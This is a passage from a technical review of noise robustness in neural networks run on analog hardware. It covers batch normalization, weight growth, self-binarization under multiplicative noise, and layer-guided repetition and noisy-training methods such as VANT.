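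Networks without batch normalization could use the same trick in principle. LeNet-5 and the MLP here use ReLU, and multiplying a ReLU's input by a positive number multiplies its output by the same number. One layer could therefore multiply its output by 10 and a later layer could divide by 10, which would make noise added between them smaller relative to the activations. Batch normalization does the dividing automatically, but without it the network has to learn both changes. If it learns only the first, all later activations and the class scores become ten times larger, apart from the effect of biases, and training may become unstable.

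### The clamping test

Borras and colleagues tested whether larger weights were responsible by repeating the noisy training with every weight clamped between −1 and 1. Clamping made the layers with weights lose much of their tolerance in networks with batch normalization, but made almost no difference in networks without it.

They also compared the weights directly by calculating their average absolute value in each layer that has weights, using networks trained with noise near the midpoint level. The table shows how many times larger this average was without clamping than with it, for LeNet-5 on CIFAR-10.

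| Layer | With batch normalization | Without |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (convolutional) | 51 | 1.7 |
| 2 (convolutional) | 30 | 0.87 |
| 3 (fully connected) | 13 | 1.1 |
| 4 (fully connected) | 24 | 0.6 |
| 5 (fully connected) | 18 | 1.1 |

This is good evidence that much of the normalized networks' tolerance comes from large weights. The weights grew, and preventing the growth reduced the tolerance. But growth doesn't explain how the layers ranked in tolerance. The first layer's weights grew the most relative to the clamped version, yet it tolerated less noise than the three inner layers.

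The right-hand column is weaker evidence than it looks because both networks in each comparison trained with noise. A ratio near 1 shows only that the weights had no tendency to grow past the limit, and they may well have grown while staying below it. In a layer with 400 inputs, weights commonly start at a few hundredths, so they could grow more than tenfold before any of them reached 1. A comparison with a network trained without noise would show whether they grew. Borras and colleagues concluded only that networks without batch normalization are less likely to learn arbitrarily large weights.

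Other researchers had already run into weight growth as a nuisance. Zhou, Kadambi and colleagues (2020), in *Noisy Machines*, trained networks with noise on the weights and noticed that, if the noise stayed the same size, the networks soon learned to enlarge their weights. They prevented this by clipping the weights to a fixed range and setting the noise in proportion to that range:

σ = η · (W_max − W_min)

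Here η is the noise level, and W_max and W_min are the limits for the layer's weights. Retraining with noise still raised ResNet-50's accuracy on ImageNet from 46.3% to 65.3% at η = 0.06. Clipping left the weights little room to grow, so noisy training must also help in other ways.

Maksimov and colleagues report one such way from their group's earlier work on sigmoid networks, where noisy training changed the weights so that later layers no longer amplified the noise. Their sigmoid function never outputs more than 1, so larger weights can raise the signal only up to that limit, and weakening the noise in later layers may work better.

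### Does batch normalization help?

In his thesis, Klein instead writes that batch normalization often reduces a network's tolerance to additive noise because it counteracts weight growth, which stops the network from using large weights to counter the noise.

Some theory supports the claim about growth. According to *Batch Normalization*, weights that are *a* times larger receive gradients *a* times smaller, which should stabilise their growth. *Theoretical Analysis of Auto Rate-Tuning by Batch Normalization* (2018) likewise describes how the learning rate falls as such weights grow. With plain gradient descent, a tenfold increase in the weights makes each further step a hundred times smaller relative to them. But the measured ratios contradict Klein's claim. Weights ended up 13 to 51 times larger than their clamped counterparts with batch normalization and hardly any larger without it.

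Klein may be right in a narrower sense. Batch normalization cancels the benefit of large weights for the layers that follow, because it scales the activations back down. When noise enters at every layer of a normalized network, large weights in earlier layers therefore don't protect the pooling and ReLU layers. Without normalization, an increase in the signal at one layer carries over to the next, so three layers that each enlarge it by a factor of 1.5 enlarge it by a factor of about 3.4 in total. This could explain why CNN-S reached a global μ of 7.89 without batch normalization and only 3.73 with it.

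His other claim, that batch normalization often lowers robustness, has more support. Under noisy training and global injection, μ was lower with batch normalization in four of the six cases in the table. Both exceptions are LeNet-5 networks. For LeNet-5 on CIFAR-10, most individual layers also tolerated more noise with batch normalization, which is consistent with the global result.

All the evidence indicates that batch normalization makes networks less robust to noise added only at inference. In all ten combinations of network and dataset in the appendix, μ was lower with batch normalization, by a factor of between 1.25 and 8. Fagbohungbe and Qian (2022) independently reached the same conclusion in *Effect of Batch Normalization on Noise Resistant Property of Deep Learning Models*. They trained VGG-16 and four ResNets on CIFAR-10 and its 100-class version, CIFAR-100, then added Gaussian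 noise to the trained weights. Networks with batch normalization lost more accuracy, and the drop in accuracy grew with the number of normalization layers. Some networks would not train without any normalization layers, so they suggest using fewer as a compromise.

However, the inference-only results can't support Klein's explanation. These networks were trained without noise, so there was no noise-driven weight growth for batch normalization to suppress. Fagbohungbe and Qian instead propose that a network's tolerance of noise comes partly from random variation in the gradients during training, which batch normalization reduces.

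A simpler possibility is that batch normalization keeps the activations small. The MLP on CIFAR-10 had a μ of 1.63 without batch normalization and 0.33 with it. If its activations were also about five times larger without batch normalization, both versions would tolerate roughly the same noise relative to their activations.

Outdated statistics may also contribute. Batch normalization uses the mean and variance of the current batch during training, but uses stored averages from training at inference. If the network trained without noise, the stored variance is too small for noisy activations, so the rescaled values are too large and the next layers receive inputs unlike any in training. Tsai, Chang and colleagues (2020), in *Robust Processing-In-Memory Neural Networks via Noise-Aware Normalization*, disturbed the weights of a trained ResNet-50, which cut its accuracy on ImageNet to 19.49%.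 They then ran training images through the disturbed network to recalculate the stored statistics, without changing any weights, and accuracy rose to 74.71%.

Much of this recovery probably comes from the noise having a nonzero average. In this test it multiplied all the weights by about 1.06, with smaller variations around that. Batch normalization with recomputed statistics removes a common factor completely, by the same equality that lets weights grow without changing the output. The noise in Walking Noise averages zero and differs from one activation to the next, so recomputing the statistics would correct the overall scale but would not change the signal-to-noise ratio.

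Still, outdated statistics could account for part of the inference-only gap. This would fit the global results, where noisy training raised μ by a larger factor with batch normalization than without it in all six cases. A network trained with noise stores statistics that include the noise, so it benefits from those statistics as well as from the training itself. Repeating the inference-only test with recalculated statistics would show how much of the gap they explain.

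Whether batch normalization helps depends on the network and on when the noise is present. It seems to hurt an unmodified network running on a noisy chip. When the networks were trained with noise, it helped LeNet-5 and hurt the others. The layer profile shows that LeNet-5's gain came with very large weights, which may not be available on a real chip.

### Comparing layers whose signals differ in size

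A profile of μ values compares the layers at the same σ, although their activations may differ greatly in size. Dividing each layer's μ by s, the spread of its clean activations, gives its noise tolerance relative to the signal. The numbers in this example are invented.

| Layer | μ | Activation spread s | μ/s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inner fully connected layer | 20 | 40 | 0.5 |
| First convolutional layer | 6 | 4 | 1.5 |
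| Pooling layer | 2 | 1 | 2.0 |

The fully connected layer is the most robust of the three when ranked by μ alone, but the most fragile when ranked by μ/s. The spread, s, has to be measured in the network trained at that noise level, because it changes as the weights grow.

The layers also differ in how many values receive noise. In the standard LeNet-5 for CIFAR-10, the first layer outputs 4,704 values and the last outputs 10, so at the same σ the first receives about 470 times as much noise energy. Measuring noise energy relative to signal energy largely removes this difference too. With n values, the noise energy is about nσ² and the signal energy is n times the average squared activation, so n cancels in the ratio. Arora and colleagues used such a relative measure for VGG-19.

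Which ranking is more useful depends on the hardware. The absolute ranking is the right one if a circuit adds the same voltage noise regardless of the signal and larger weights produce larger voltages. But a memory cell has a maximum conductance, and chip designers commonly map the largest weight in a layer to that maximum. If all the weights in the layer become 50 times larger, the mapping divides them by 50. The conductances, currents and noise stay the same, so the layer gains nothing from the larger weights. The formula in *Noisy Machines* has the same effect, because its noise grows with the range of the weights.

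Borras and colleagues were aware of the problem. They expected physical limits or quantization to cap the weights on a real device, and thought that with batch normalization the weights would probably grow close to that cap. The clamped profile is the better guide for such a device, though the activations still differ in size from layer to layer.

The experiments have other limits. LeNet-5 has only about 60,000 weights, and Borras and colleagues left residual and attention-based networks for later work. They also added only independent Gaussian noise to the activations, which does not represent programming errors or drift.

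The sigmoid networks of Maksimov and colleagues avoid most of the problem with scale, because the activations in every hidden layer lie between 0 and 1. When noise was added after the activation function, the first hidden layer was the most fragile in the narrower and wider versions too, from 10 neurons to 350. Maksimov and colleagues trained the networks without noise, so the weights could not adapt to it. The low tolerance of early layers is therefore probably not just a side effect of measuring noise in absolute units. No independent result of this kind supports the high tolerance of the inner layers in LeNet-5, and much of that tolerance comes from weights that a chip may not be able to store.

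## Multiplicative and mixed noise: layers that keep working at extreme noise levels

Larger weights don't protect against multiplicative noise, because the noise grows with the activations. Borras and colleagues otherwise expected results similar to those for additive noise, and the curves did look similar when they injected noise at every layer. Even with noisy training, μ lay between 0.62 and 0.97 in every network they tested. When they injected noise at only one layer, during both training and inference, some layers of networks with batch normalization kept working at σ = 10¹⁰. LeNet-5 on CIFAR-10 lost at most 10 percentage points of accuracy when the noise was at one of these layers, but noise at the last layers reduced its accuracy to chance.

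Without batch normalization, no network consistently kept working under extreme noise at a single layer, even though batch normalization usually made little difference to the global figures. For LeNet-5 on CIFAR-10, μ was 0.625 without it and 0.629 with it, and in nine of the ten pairs of networks the difference was at most 4%.

Dropout, a training method that sets a random fraction p of the activations to zero, helps show how large these noise levels are. According to *Variational Dropout and the Local Reparameterization Trick* (2015), multiplicative Gaussian noise has the same relative mean and variance as dropout if σ² = p/(1−p). The global limits therefore correspond to dropping between 28% and 48% of the activations in each layer. At σ = 10¹⁰, the matching dropout would leave about one activation in 10²⁰, too few for any network to work. The comparison fails here because dropout sets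 active neurons to zero, whereas a Gaussian factor almost never does.

### How zeros carry information through the noise

Zero times any factor is still zero. Borras and colleagues looked at the activations of an MLP that they had trained on MNIST with very strong noise at one layer. After the noise, the values formed two clusters, one around zero and one just below σ. They call this self-binarization, and it seems to work as follows:

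1. The layers before the noise learn to make some activations zero, or almost zero, and others clearly nonzero. Which ones are zero depends on the image.
2. The noise multiplies each activation by a different random factor. Zeros stay at zero, while the other values become very large, with a random size and sign.
3. The later layers learn to respond to whether a value is near zero and to ignore everything else about it.

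Suppose σ = 100, so the noise multiplies an activation x by 1 + 100ε. The table shows the result for three random values of ε.

| Clean activation | ε = −0.8 | ε = 0.4 | ε = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | −158 | 82 | 302 |
| 3 | −237 | 123 | 453 |

The later layers can't distinguish a 2 from a 3, because the noise ε changes the result far more than the difference between 2 and 3 does. But they can easily distinguish either value from 0. If they treat any value beyond ±10 as active, they misclassify a 3 as a 0 only about 2.7% of the time.

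They also have to treat −237 and 453 alike. Two ReLU neurons with opposite weights can do this because one passes on positive values and the other passes on negative values with the sign reversed, so their sum is the absolute value.

Raising σ from 100 to 10¹⁰ makes the task only slightly harder. When σ is large, the noisy activation is approximately σεx, so the numbers in the table all grow by a factor of about 10⁸ and keep the same pattern. Batch normalization in a later layer then divides out the common factor. Tolerating σ = 10¹⁰ is therefore only slightly more impressive than tolerating σ = 100. This scaling also supports the claim by Borras and colleagues, on the research group's website, that self-binarization can mitigate "arbitrarily large amounts of noise".

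However, each noise level had its own trained network. A network trained at σ = 10¹⁰ would probably fail on a chip with little noise, because normalizing with its stored batch statistics would shrink clean activations to almost zero.

ReLU layers produce exact zeros, but convolutional layers rarely do, and a convolutional layer of LeNet-5 also self-binarized. Exact zeros may not be necessary. For large σ,

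ln|y| ≈ ln σ + ln|x| + ln|ε|

The last term has a standard deviation of about 1.1 however large σ is, which corresponds to a factor of about 3 in |y|. If a layer's active values are a hundred times larger than its inactive ones, later layers can still separate most of the active values from the inactive ones.

Training probably also benefits because the backward pass leaves out the noise. The true derivative of y with respect to x is 1 + σε, which would make the gradients enormous and their signs random. The backward pass instead uses the average of this derivative, which is 1.

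Radio signals that fade unpredictably are a close parallel from information theory. The channel multiplies the signal by a random factor, and the receiver adds noise. *Capacity of The Discrete-Time Non-Coherent Memoryless Rayleigh Fading Channels at Low SNR* (2008) notes that, if neither sender nor receiver knows the factor, the best signal uses a finite number of discrete values, one of which is zero. Self-binarizing layers develop a similar code.

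### Evidence that the exact values don't matter

If later layers use only whether a value is zero or nonzero, replacing the exact values should barely affect accuracy. Borras and colleagues tested this on the trained MLP, without retraining it, by setting all values near zero to exactly zero and replacing those in each of the other clusters with their average. This left two or three values, depending on whether they kept positive and negative values apart. Accuracy fell only marginally when they did this at the output of the noisy layer, and more at most other points. This is good evidence for self-binarization because it also rules out the possibility that the network was still using rough differences in size among the active values.

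In the abstract, they write that the model's parameters self-binarize, but the histograms and this test concern its activations.

The test used an easy case, since handwritten digits are already nearly black and white. The clusters were harder to see with other datasets and with convolutional networks. The MLP also kept a much larger share of its accuracy on MNIST than on CIFAR-10 or speech. On all three, that share generally rose as the noise moved deeper into the network, then collapsed near the network's output. Deeper noise may do less damage because more layers come before it to prepare the pattern of zeros.

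Larger networks may contain much of this code even without noisy training. In *The Sign Code*, Göring, Zhang and colleagues (2026) split each activation into a sign and a magnitude. In a ReLU network, the sign records whether a neuron is active. They replaced every magnitude in every layer of a trained ResNet-18 with a random positive number and restored the original signs at each layer. Accuracy on CIFAR-10 was still 93–95%. A fully connected ReLU network on SVHN lost about 36 percentage points, so the signs alone do not always preserve accuracy.

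The same experiments suggest why a network must train with multiplicative noise to tolerate it. Reversing the signs of 20% of the activations in every layer cut accuracy to about chance. Multiplicative noise reverses a sign whenever 1 + σε is negative, which happens 16% of the time at σ = 1 and almost half the time at very large σ. An ordinary network has never learned to treat a large negative activation as equivalent to a large positive one.

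### Why the last layers fail

Borras and colleagues suggest that the last layers fail because no batch normalization follows them, so the network cannot decode the pattern. Only a ReLU and the output layer come after the last batch normalization. If the noise enters before that ReLU, nothing returns the huge values to a normal scale. If it enters after the ReLU, the output layer sums values with random signs, and no later ReLU can turn them into absolute values.

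Noise on the class scores is worse still, because the prediction is the class with the highest score. Even if only the correct class had a nonzero score, the network would predict it only when its random factor was positive, about half the time. Training is unlikely to find even this solution. Suppose the correct class has a clean score of 1, the others have 0, and σ = 10¹⁰. With ε = −0.8, the correct score becomes −8 × 10⁹, and the cross-entropy loss normally used in training is about 8 × 10⁹. If all ten scores are zero, the loss is only 2.3. Training therefore pushes all the scores towards zero, which amounts to guessing.

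Global injection always includes these last layers, so it doesn't show how much noise the other layers can tolerate. Even if all the earlier layers kept working at σ = 10¹⁰, the network's output would still limit its global μ. The other layers may also lower the global μ, because under global injection a layer that has to decode a pattern of zeros is noisy too. Injecting noise everywhere except in the last few layers would distinguish between the two explanations.

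How fragile the last layers are depends on the kind of noise. *Impact of white noise in artificial neural networks trained for classification* (2024) reports that additive noise in the output layer barely affected a trained classifier, while noise in the hidden layer did considerable harm. In LeNet-5 without batch normalization, the last two layers tolerated the most additive noise. Layer-by-layer results for additive noise can therefore badly mispredict the effects of multiplicative noise.

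### Accuracy curves with two steps

Without batch normalization, some self-binarization may still occur. Borras and colleagues injected multiplicative noise at the third layer of such a LeNet-5 on CIFAR-10. Accuracy first fell to a plateau, stayed there as σ increased, and then fell again to the level of guessing. They fitted the curve with two logistic functions stacked on top of each other, which can be written as

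F(σ) = A₁ / (1 + e^((σ−μ₁)/s₁)) + A₂ / (1 + e^((σ−μ₂)/s₂)) + a_min

Here A₁ and A₂ are the heights of the two steps, μ₁ and μ₂ their positions, and s₁ and s₂ their widths.

They assume that the network self-binarizes on the plateau until it can no longer compensate for the size of the activations. This is plausible, since without batch normalization the weights have to cancel a factor of σ. But on parts of the curve, accuracy also varied widely between training runs. If some runs learned to binarize and others failed, their average accuracy could also form a plateau.

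A single μ describes such a curve poorly. Suppose accuracy falls from 70% to a plateau at σ = 1, and then to 10% at σ = 1,000. If the plateau is at 45%, accuracy crosses 40%, the midpoint between its best and worst values, near σ = 1,000. Lowering the plateau to 35% moves the crossing to near σ = 1, which reduces μ by a factor of about a thousand.

μ is just as misleading for the layers that survive. If accuracy falls from 75% to 68% and stays there, the midpoint is 71.5%, and μ might be as low as 1. A layer that falls from 75% to 10% around the same σ would get the same score. Borras and colleagues therefore compared layers by a_min, the accuracy that remains at very high noise.

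### When both kinds of noise occur together

Self-binarization depends on zeros staying at zero, and additive noise moves them. To see which effect wins, Borras and colleagues trained LeNet-5 with both kinds of noise at layer 5. They chose this layer because it had tolerated additive noise well and could also self-binarize. They tried many combinations of strengths, in both orders:

Multiplicative first: y = x · (1 + σ_m ε_m) + σ_a ε_a

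Additive first: y = (x + σ_a ε_a) · (1 + σ_m ε_m)

Here σ_m and σ_a are the strengths of the multiplicative and additive noise, and ε_m and ε_a are independent random numbers. The results fell into four regimes.

| Multiplicative noise | Additive noise | Multiplicative first | Additive first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | Weak | Nearly full accuracy | Nearly full accuracy |
| Weak | Strong | Gradual fall to guessing | Gradual fall to guessing |
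| Strong | Weak | Self-binarization | Self-binarization |
| Strong | Strong | Self-binarization until σ_a is about 10 times σ_m | Guessing |

The order matters only when both kinds are strong. For a given clean activation x, the variance of the noisy value is

Multiplicative first: x²σ_m² + σ_a²

Additive first: x²σ_m² + σ_a²(1 + σ_m²)

When additive noise is applied first, the multiplicative noise also amplifies it. For example, with σ_m = σ_a = 100, applying multiplicative noise first gives the noisy values of x = 0 and x = 3 standard deviations of 100 and 316. A later layer can often distinguish them, especially by combining several neurons. If additive noise comes first, the standard deviations are about 10,000 and 10,005, which are nearly indistinguishable.

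The first formula also helps explain the factor of 10. An active value stands out if |x|σ_m is not much smaller than σ_a. A layer that tolerates σ_a = 10σ_m therefore probably has active values of about 10 or more, although smaller values would be enough if the network averages over many activations. The factor probably depends on the layer and on how large its weights can grow.

Borras and colleagues conclude that if hardware has too much additive noise, adding multiplicative noise before it might make the network more robust. Klein repeats the idea in his thesis. The arithmetic is right, but the practical advice is doubtful. Multiplicative noise helps here only because it makes the active values about σ_m times larger before the additive noise arrives. An ordinary amplifier with a gain of σ_m would enlarge them as much without distorting them. Either method needs a circuit that can handle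 the larger signals.

Real devices may not follow either formula exactly. Kolesnikov and Semenova (2025), in *Internal noise in hardware deep and recurrent neural networks helps with learning*, use a formula that applies multiplicative noise first, based on an optical neural network. *Fundamental aspects of noise in analog-hardware neural networks* reports measurements of such a system and attributes multiplicative noise to the camera and the laser, and additive noise to the light modulator and the readout detector. Laser noise scales all the neurons by the same factor, unlike the independent noise in Walking Noise. Kolesnikov and Semenova found that shared multiplicative noise generally did less harm than the other kinds.

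### What a score for one layer measures

The paper Klein co-wrote links the extreme tolerance to training with noise. His thesis places it in experiments that injected noise "during inference", which could mean that networks trained without noise have it too, though he also writes that networks learn to self-binarize. The paper's account is much more likely. Without noisy training, the global μ for multiplicative noise was only 0.22 to 0.55. The small digit classifier of Maksimov and colleagues, also trained without noise, had already lost about half its accuracy at σ = 1.4, with noise in its only hidden layer.

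Training with noise alone is not enough. Kolesnikov and Semenova trained a similar classifier with multiplicative noise of σ = 1 in its hidden layer, but it reached only about 65% accuracy on MNIST. Reducing the noise during testing raised accuracy to about 80%, still below the roughly 90% of a network trained and tested without noise. Their network had only 20 hidden neurons and no batch normalization, and its sigmoid function never outputs exactly zero. Any of these could have prevented it from self-binarizing.

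The high scores in the profile therefore show what a network can learn when one layer is noisy and the layers around it are clean. For a chip with strong multiplicative noise in every layer, the global limit of about 1 is the safer guide. The single-layer scores are more relevant to a machine that confines most of its noise to one stage. *Quantum-limited stochastic optical neural networks operating at a few quanta per activation* (2023) describes such a network, whose very noisy hidden layer detects single photons. Using more light in the output layer reduced the noise there and raised accuracy towards the 99.2% that the experimenters obtained by computing that layer digitally.

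## From layer profile to hardening: repeating fragile layers and training with noise

The simplest way to use a layer profile is to have the chip run each fragile layer n times on the same input and average the results. Averaging keeps the signal the same but partly cancels independent errors, so the standard deviation of the noise falls from σ to σ/√n. Two runs reduce the noise by 29%, and four runs halve it. This requires no retraining, but the extra runs take time and energy each time the network is used.

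Averaging over repeated runs cannot remove programming errors, because they stay the same in every run. *Dynamic Precision Analog Computing for Neural Networks* (Garg, Lou and colleagues, 2021) also describes averaging over several copies of each weight, stored in separate memory cells. This takes chip area instead of time, and it should reduce programming errors too, because each copy has its own errors.

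### The 1/μ rule

Borras and colleagues used their layer profiles to decide how often to run each layer. They made the number of runs n_i proportional to 1/μ_i and rounded to whole numbers without changing the total. They give no derivation, but the rule follows from the simple model in which the variances from all layers add up at the output, so that 1/μ_global² = Σ 1/μ_i². Running layer i n_i times raises its midpoint to √n_i · μ_i, which gives

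1/μ_global² = Σ 1/(n_i μ_i²)

The best allocation makes this sum as small as possible for a fixed total of N runs. One more run of layer i lowers the sum by roughly 1/(n_i² μ_i²). If an extra run saved more in one layer than in another, moving a run between them would lower the sum further. At the minimum the savings are therefore equal, so n_i μ_i is the same for every layer:

n_i = N · (1/μ_i) / Σ_j (1/μ_j)

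A layer that tolerates half as much noise contributes four times as much variance but gets only twice as many runs, because each additional run of the same layer helps less than the one before.

Network B from the earlier illustration has μ_i = 1.05 in one layer and 6.56 in the other four. For ten runs, the formula gives 6.1 runs to the fragile layer and 0.98 to each of the others, which rounds to {6,1,1,1,1}. The sum is then 0.907/6 + 4 × 0.0232 = 0.244, so μ_global is about 2.02. Running every layer twice, {2,2,2,2,2}, also uses ten runs but raises μ_global only to 1.41. In network A, where all layers are equally fragile, the rule gives two runs to each layer, so it has no advantage over repeating every layer equally.

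Before rounding, the advantage over uniform repetition depends only on how uneven the profile is:

μ_guided / μ_uniform = √(1 + v²)

Here v is the standard deviation of the values 1/μ_i divided by their mean. For network B the ratio is 1.43.

### Six tests of guided repetition

Borras and colleagues tested the rule on six networks without retraining them. They injected additive noise throughout each network, using the global midpoint level for inference-only noise. One version ran every layer twice, and the guided version distributed the same total number of runs according to the profile. The run counts for the MNIST network without batch normalization come from Klein's thesis. The last column applies the √(1 + v²) formula to the run counts, which are roughly proportional to 1/μ_i.

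| Network | Guided runs | Accuracy, uniform | Accuracy, guided | Predicted rise in μ over uniform |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MLP, MNIST, with batch norm. | {6,1,3,3,2,1,2,1,1,1,1} | 71.4% | 80.6% | 24% |
| MLP, MNIST, without | {8,1,2,1,1,1,1,1} | 68.2% | 87.1% | 52% |
| MLP, CIFAR-10, with | {1,1,3,4,2,2,3,2,1,2,1} | 41.7% | 43.7% | 11% |
| MLP, CIFAR-10, without | {4,1,1,1,1,1,2,5} | 38.9% | 43.4% | 25% |
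| LeNet-5, CIFAR-10, with | {3,2,3,3,3,1,3,4} and then {2,1,1,2,1,1,1,1} | 58.5% | 61.1% | 12% |
| LeNet-5, CIFAR-10, without | {4,3,4,3,1,3,1,1,1,1,1,1} | 57.2% | 62.4% | 17% |

Guided repetition did better in all six cases, by 2.0 to 18.9 percentage points. The smaller gains are less certain. For LeNet-5 with batch normalization, the two accuracies differ by only 2.6 points, and their uncertainties are 1.4 and 1.0 points.

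The gains roughly match the prediction. The network with the most uneven run counts gained by far the most, and the two with the most even counts gained the least. The MLP on CIFAR-10 without batch normalization gained less than expected from its 25%, possibly because a small MLP is much less accurate on CIFAR-10 than on MNIST even without noise, so it has less accuracy to recover.

LeNet-5 without batch normalization has a clean accuracy of about 75%, so it should reach about 42.5% at its midpoint noise level without any repetition. Running everything twice added about 15 points, and redistributing the runs added another 5.

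The largest gain, in the MNIST network without batch normalization, seems to come from averaging noisy copies of the input image. The lengths of the lists and the layer numbers in the paper imply that the first entry in each list is the network's input, before any layer with weights, so half of this network's sixteen runs went into averaging the image. Averaging eight copies reduces the noise on each pixel from 0.47 to 0.17, while averaging two reduces it only to 0.33. The input was the weak point, as the profile showed, but someone who already suspected that could have tried averaging without a profile.

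### Layers that cost more to run

The budget in these tests counts every run equally, regardless of how much computation the layer needs. In LeNet-5, the first convolutional layer needs about 353,000 multiplications per image and the output layer needs 840, so one extra run of the convolutional layer takes about as much computation as 420 extra runs of the output layer.

Counting runs mostly overstated the computation the guided version needed, because many of its extra runs went to the input, pooling, ReLU and batch normalization, which involve few multiplications or none. If the first entry is the input, the guided versions of the four MLPs needed about half as many multiplications as the uniform ones. Guided LeNet-5 needed about 23% fewer than uniform LeNet-5 with batch normalization and 4% more without it.

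This may save little on a real chip, because many designs use analog circuits only for the matrix multiplications and do pooling and ReLU digitally. Pooling and ReLU would then have no analog noise to average away, so the extra runs would have to go to layers with weights.

It is easy to add cost to the rule. If one run of layer i costs c_i, the same argument about equal savings per unit of cost gives

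n_i ∝ 1 / (μ_i √c_i)

Of two equally fragile layers, one that costs a hundred times less should run ten times as often.

Garg and colleagues had already included energy use in a similar scheme in 2021, without measuring a single-layer profile. In their scheme, layer i uses energy E_i for each multiplication, and its noise is proportional to 1/√E_i, as in repetition. They used gradient descent to find the values of E_i that gave the best predictions within a limit on total energy, which took into account how many multiplications each layer performs. The network's weights stayed fixed. The search used 4% of the training images and took less than ten minutes on one graphics processor.

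The table compares uniform and learned allocations for ResNet-50 on ImageNet with simulated thermal noise. Its accuracy without this noise was 75.5%.

| Average energy per multiplication (relative) | Uniform | Learned |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 36.5% | 51.1% |
| 5 | 66.4% | 70.8% |
| 10 | 71.2% | 73.7% |
| 20 | 73.2% | 74.7% |

The learned allocation matters most when energy is scarce. With plenty of energy, hardly any accuracy is left to recover.

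Garg and colleagues also searched for the lowest energy at which each network lost less than two percentage points of accuracy. For five image classifiers and three kinds of noise, they report savings of 43 to 96% when they set the energy separately for each channel within a layer. Their results for whole layers work out to savings of 41 to 88%. For the language model BERT, the saving was 24%. They suggest BERT gained less because none of its large layers needs high precision, whereas the first and last layers of the image classifiers do. In ResNet-50, the first few layers and the last received more than ten times as much energy per multiplication as the others.

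These energies cover only the matrix multiplications. The simulations leave out the energy used to convert signals and move data. The results are still good evidence that treating layers differently helps, and they come from larger networks than those Borras and colleagues used. They are weaker evidence for single-layer injection, because the search adjusted all the layers together while all of them were noisy. It could account for interactions that a profile measured one layer at a time misses.

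### Hardening the whole network without a profile

Training can also make a network more tolerant of noise even if no one knows which layers are fragile. Wang and colleagues compared two such training methods on CIFAR-10, using additive noise of equal strength at every layer.

The first approach was quantization-aware training, which rounds weights and activations during training so that the network adapts to the rounding. The scaling factor is the gap between neighbouring permitted values. Dynamic scaling adjusts this gap to the activations, while constant scaling uses one fixed gap everywhere.

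Dynamic scaling kept almost all of the clean accuracy but made all three networks less robust. At 8 bits, it lowered μ from 0.154 to 0.024 for VGG-11. Constant scaling could raise μ. For LeNet-5 with 8-bit values, Wang and colleagues measured a μ of 0.357 at a scaling factor of 0.5, 1.057 at 8 and 1.736 at 512. But the larger factors reduced accuracy, which had already fallen from 75% to 70% at a factor of 8.

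Coarse rounding probably helps in two ways. If the noise enters before the rounding, it removes any error smaller than half the gap between rounding levels. It also turns activations smaller than half the gap into zeros, so training pushes the network toward larger ones. Noise of a fixed size then has less effect, as it does when weights grow during noisy training.

The deeper networks gained much less. VGG-11 reached at most 0.23, while its accuracy fell from 87.7% to 78.3%, and at a factor of 3 it did no better than guessing. ResNet-18 reached 0.665 while keeping 86.5% accuracy, but it collapsed at a factor of 10.

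The second approach was noisy training, with the same strength of noise during training as in use.

| Network | μ without hardening | Highest μ with quantization alone | μ with noisy training |
|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet-5 | 0.286 | 1.736 | 2.59 |
| VGG-11 | 0.154 | 0.23 | 2.957 |
| ResNet-18 | 0.494 | 0.665 | 3.023 |

Noisy training raised μ by factors of about 9, 19 and 6. Adding quantization to it did not change the networks' robustness, so an engineer can shrink a network without reducing its tolerance to noise.

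Wang and colleagues, like Klein, attribute ResNet-18's lead over VGG-11 before hardening to its skip connections. In each block, the main path contains three noisy layers, while the skip connection contains one or none, so a large part of the signal picks up little noise. This would explain why ResNet-18 leads despite having more noisy layers, 33 against 27. Single-layer injection could test this explanation. If it is right, noise on a skip connection should do more harm than the same noise inside the main path.

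Whatever the cause, the advantage mostly disappears with noisy training. Before noisy training, the most robust network tolerated more than three times as much noise as the least robust one. Afterwards the difference was about 17%, and VGG-11 had gone from last place to a close second. How architectures compare when trained without noise could therefore be a poor guide to how they will compare after noisy training.

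### When the noise level changes

The μ of 2.59 for noisy training comes from a series of LeNet-5 networks, one trained for each noise level, so it doesn't measure how well any single network works across the whole range.

The noise on real chips changes with temperature, supply voltage and age, and it differs between chips. Wang, Borras and colleagues (2025), in *Variance-Aware Noisy Training*, trained LeNet-5 with noise at σ = 1.0 and then tested it at different noise levels. Accuracy was highest at 1.0 and fell when the noise was weaker or stronger.

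Here, accuracy fell when the noise was weaker than in training as well as when it was stronger. In the small classifier that Kolesnikov and Semenova trained with multiplicative noise, by contrast, reducing the noise raised accuracy. The likely reason for the difference is that additive noise changes the average output of a ReLU as well as its spread. If a neuron's clean input is 0, its clean output is also 0, but with additive noise of strength σ, ReLU cuts off the negative half of the noise and keeps the positive half, so the average output is about 0.4σ. A network trained at σ = 1 adapts to an offset of 0.4. Without noise the offset disappears, and at σ = 2 it doubles, so in both cases later layers receive inputs that are wrong on average. Batch normalization can add to the problem because its stored statistics also include the training noise.

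Variance-Aware Noisy Training (VANT) varies the noise level during training. For every image it draws a level σ_var, then uses that level to draw a separate noise value x for every activation:

σ_var ~ N(α · σ_train, θ)

x ~ N(0, σ_var)

N(m, s) is a normal distribution with mean m and standard deviation s, and σ_train is the noise level measured on the chip. The parameter θ sets how much the level varies, and α shifts its average. Setting θ = 0 and α = 1 gives ordinary noisy training.

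Wang and colleagues measured the area under each method's accuracy–noise curve between σ = 0.1 and σ = 3.0. They divided it by the area obtained by training a separate network for each noise level, and called the ratio the relative area under the curve (rAUC). A network that matches these separately trained networks at every level scores 100%. They also compared VANT's accuracy at σ_train with that of ordinary noisy training, and chose the α and θ that gave the highest rAUC without losing accuracy at σ_train.

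α made little difference in these tests, and Wang and colleagues fixed it at 0.45. The best θ was roughly 0.4 · σ_train. With these values, the average noise level in training is less than half the chip's, and only about one image in twelve gets noise as strong as the chip's. It seems odd that training with mostly weaker noise preserves accuracy at σ_train. They explain that varying the level moves the point of highest accuracy towards stronger noise, and a low α moves it back. Perhaps the noisiest images influence training disproportionately because they produce the largest errors.

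The table gives the rAUC of ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10.

| σ_train | Ordinary noisy training | VANT |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 37.9% | 43.2% |
| 0.3 | 48.1% | 51.8% |
| 0.5 | 58.6% | 86.5% |
| 0.9 | 71.0% | 94.1% |
| 1.5 | 82.0% | 97.5% |
| 2.1 | 83.7% | 97.0% |

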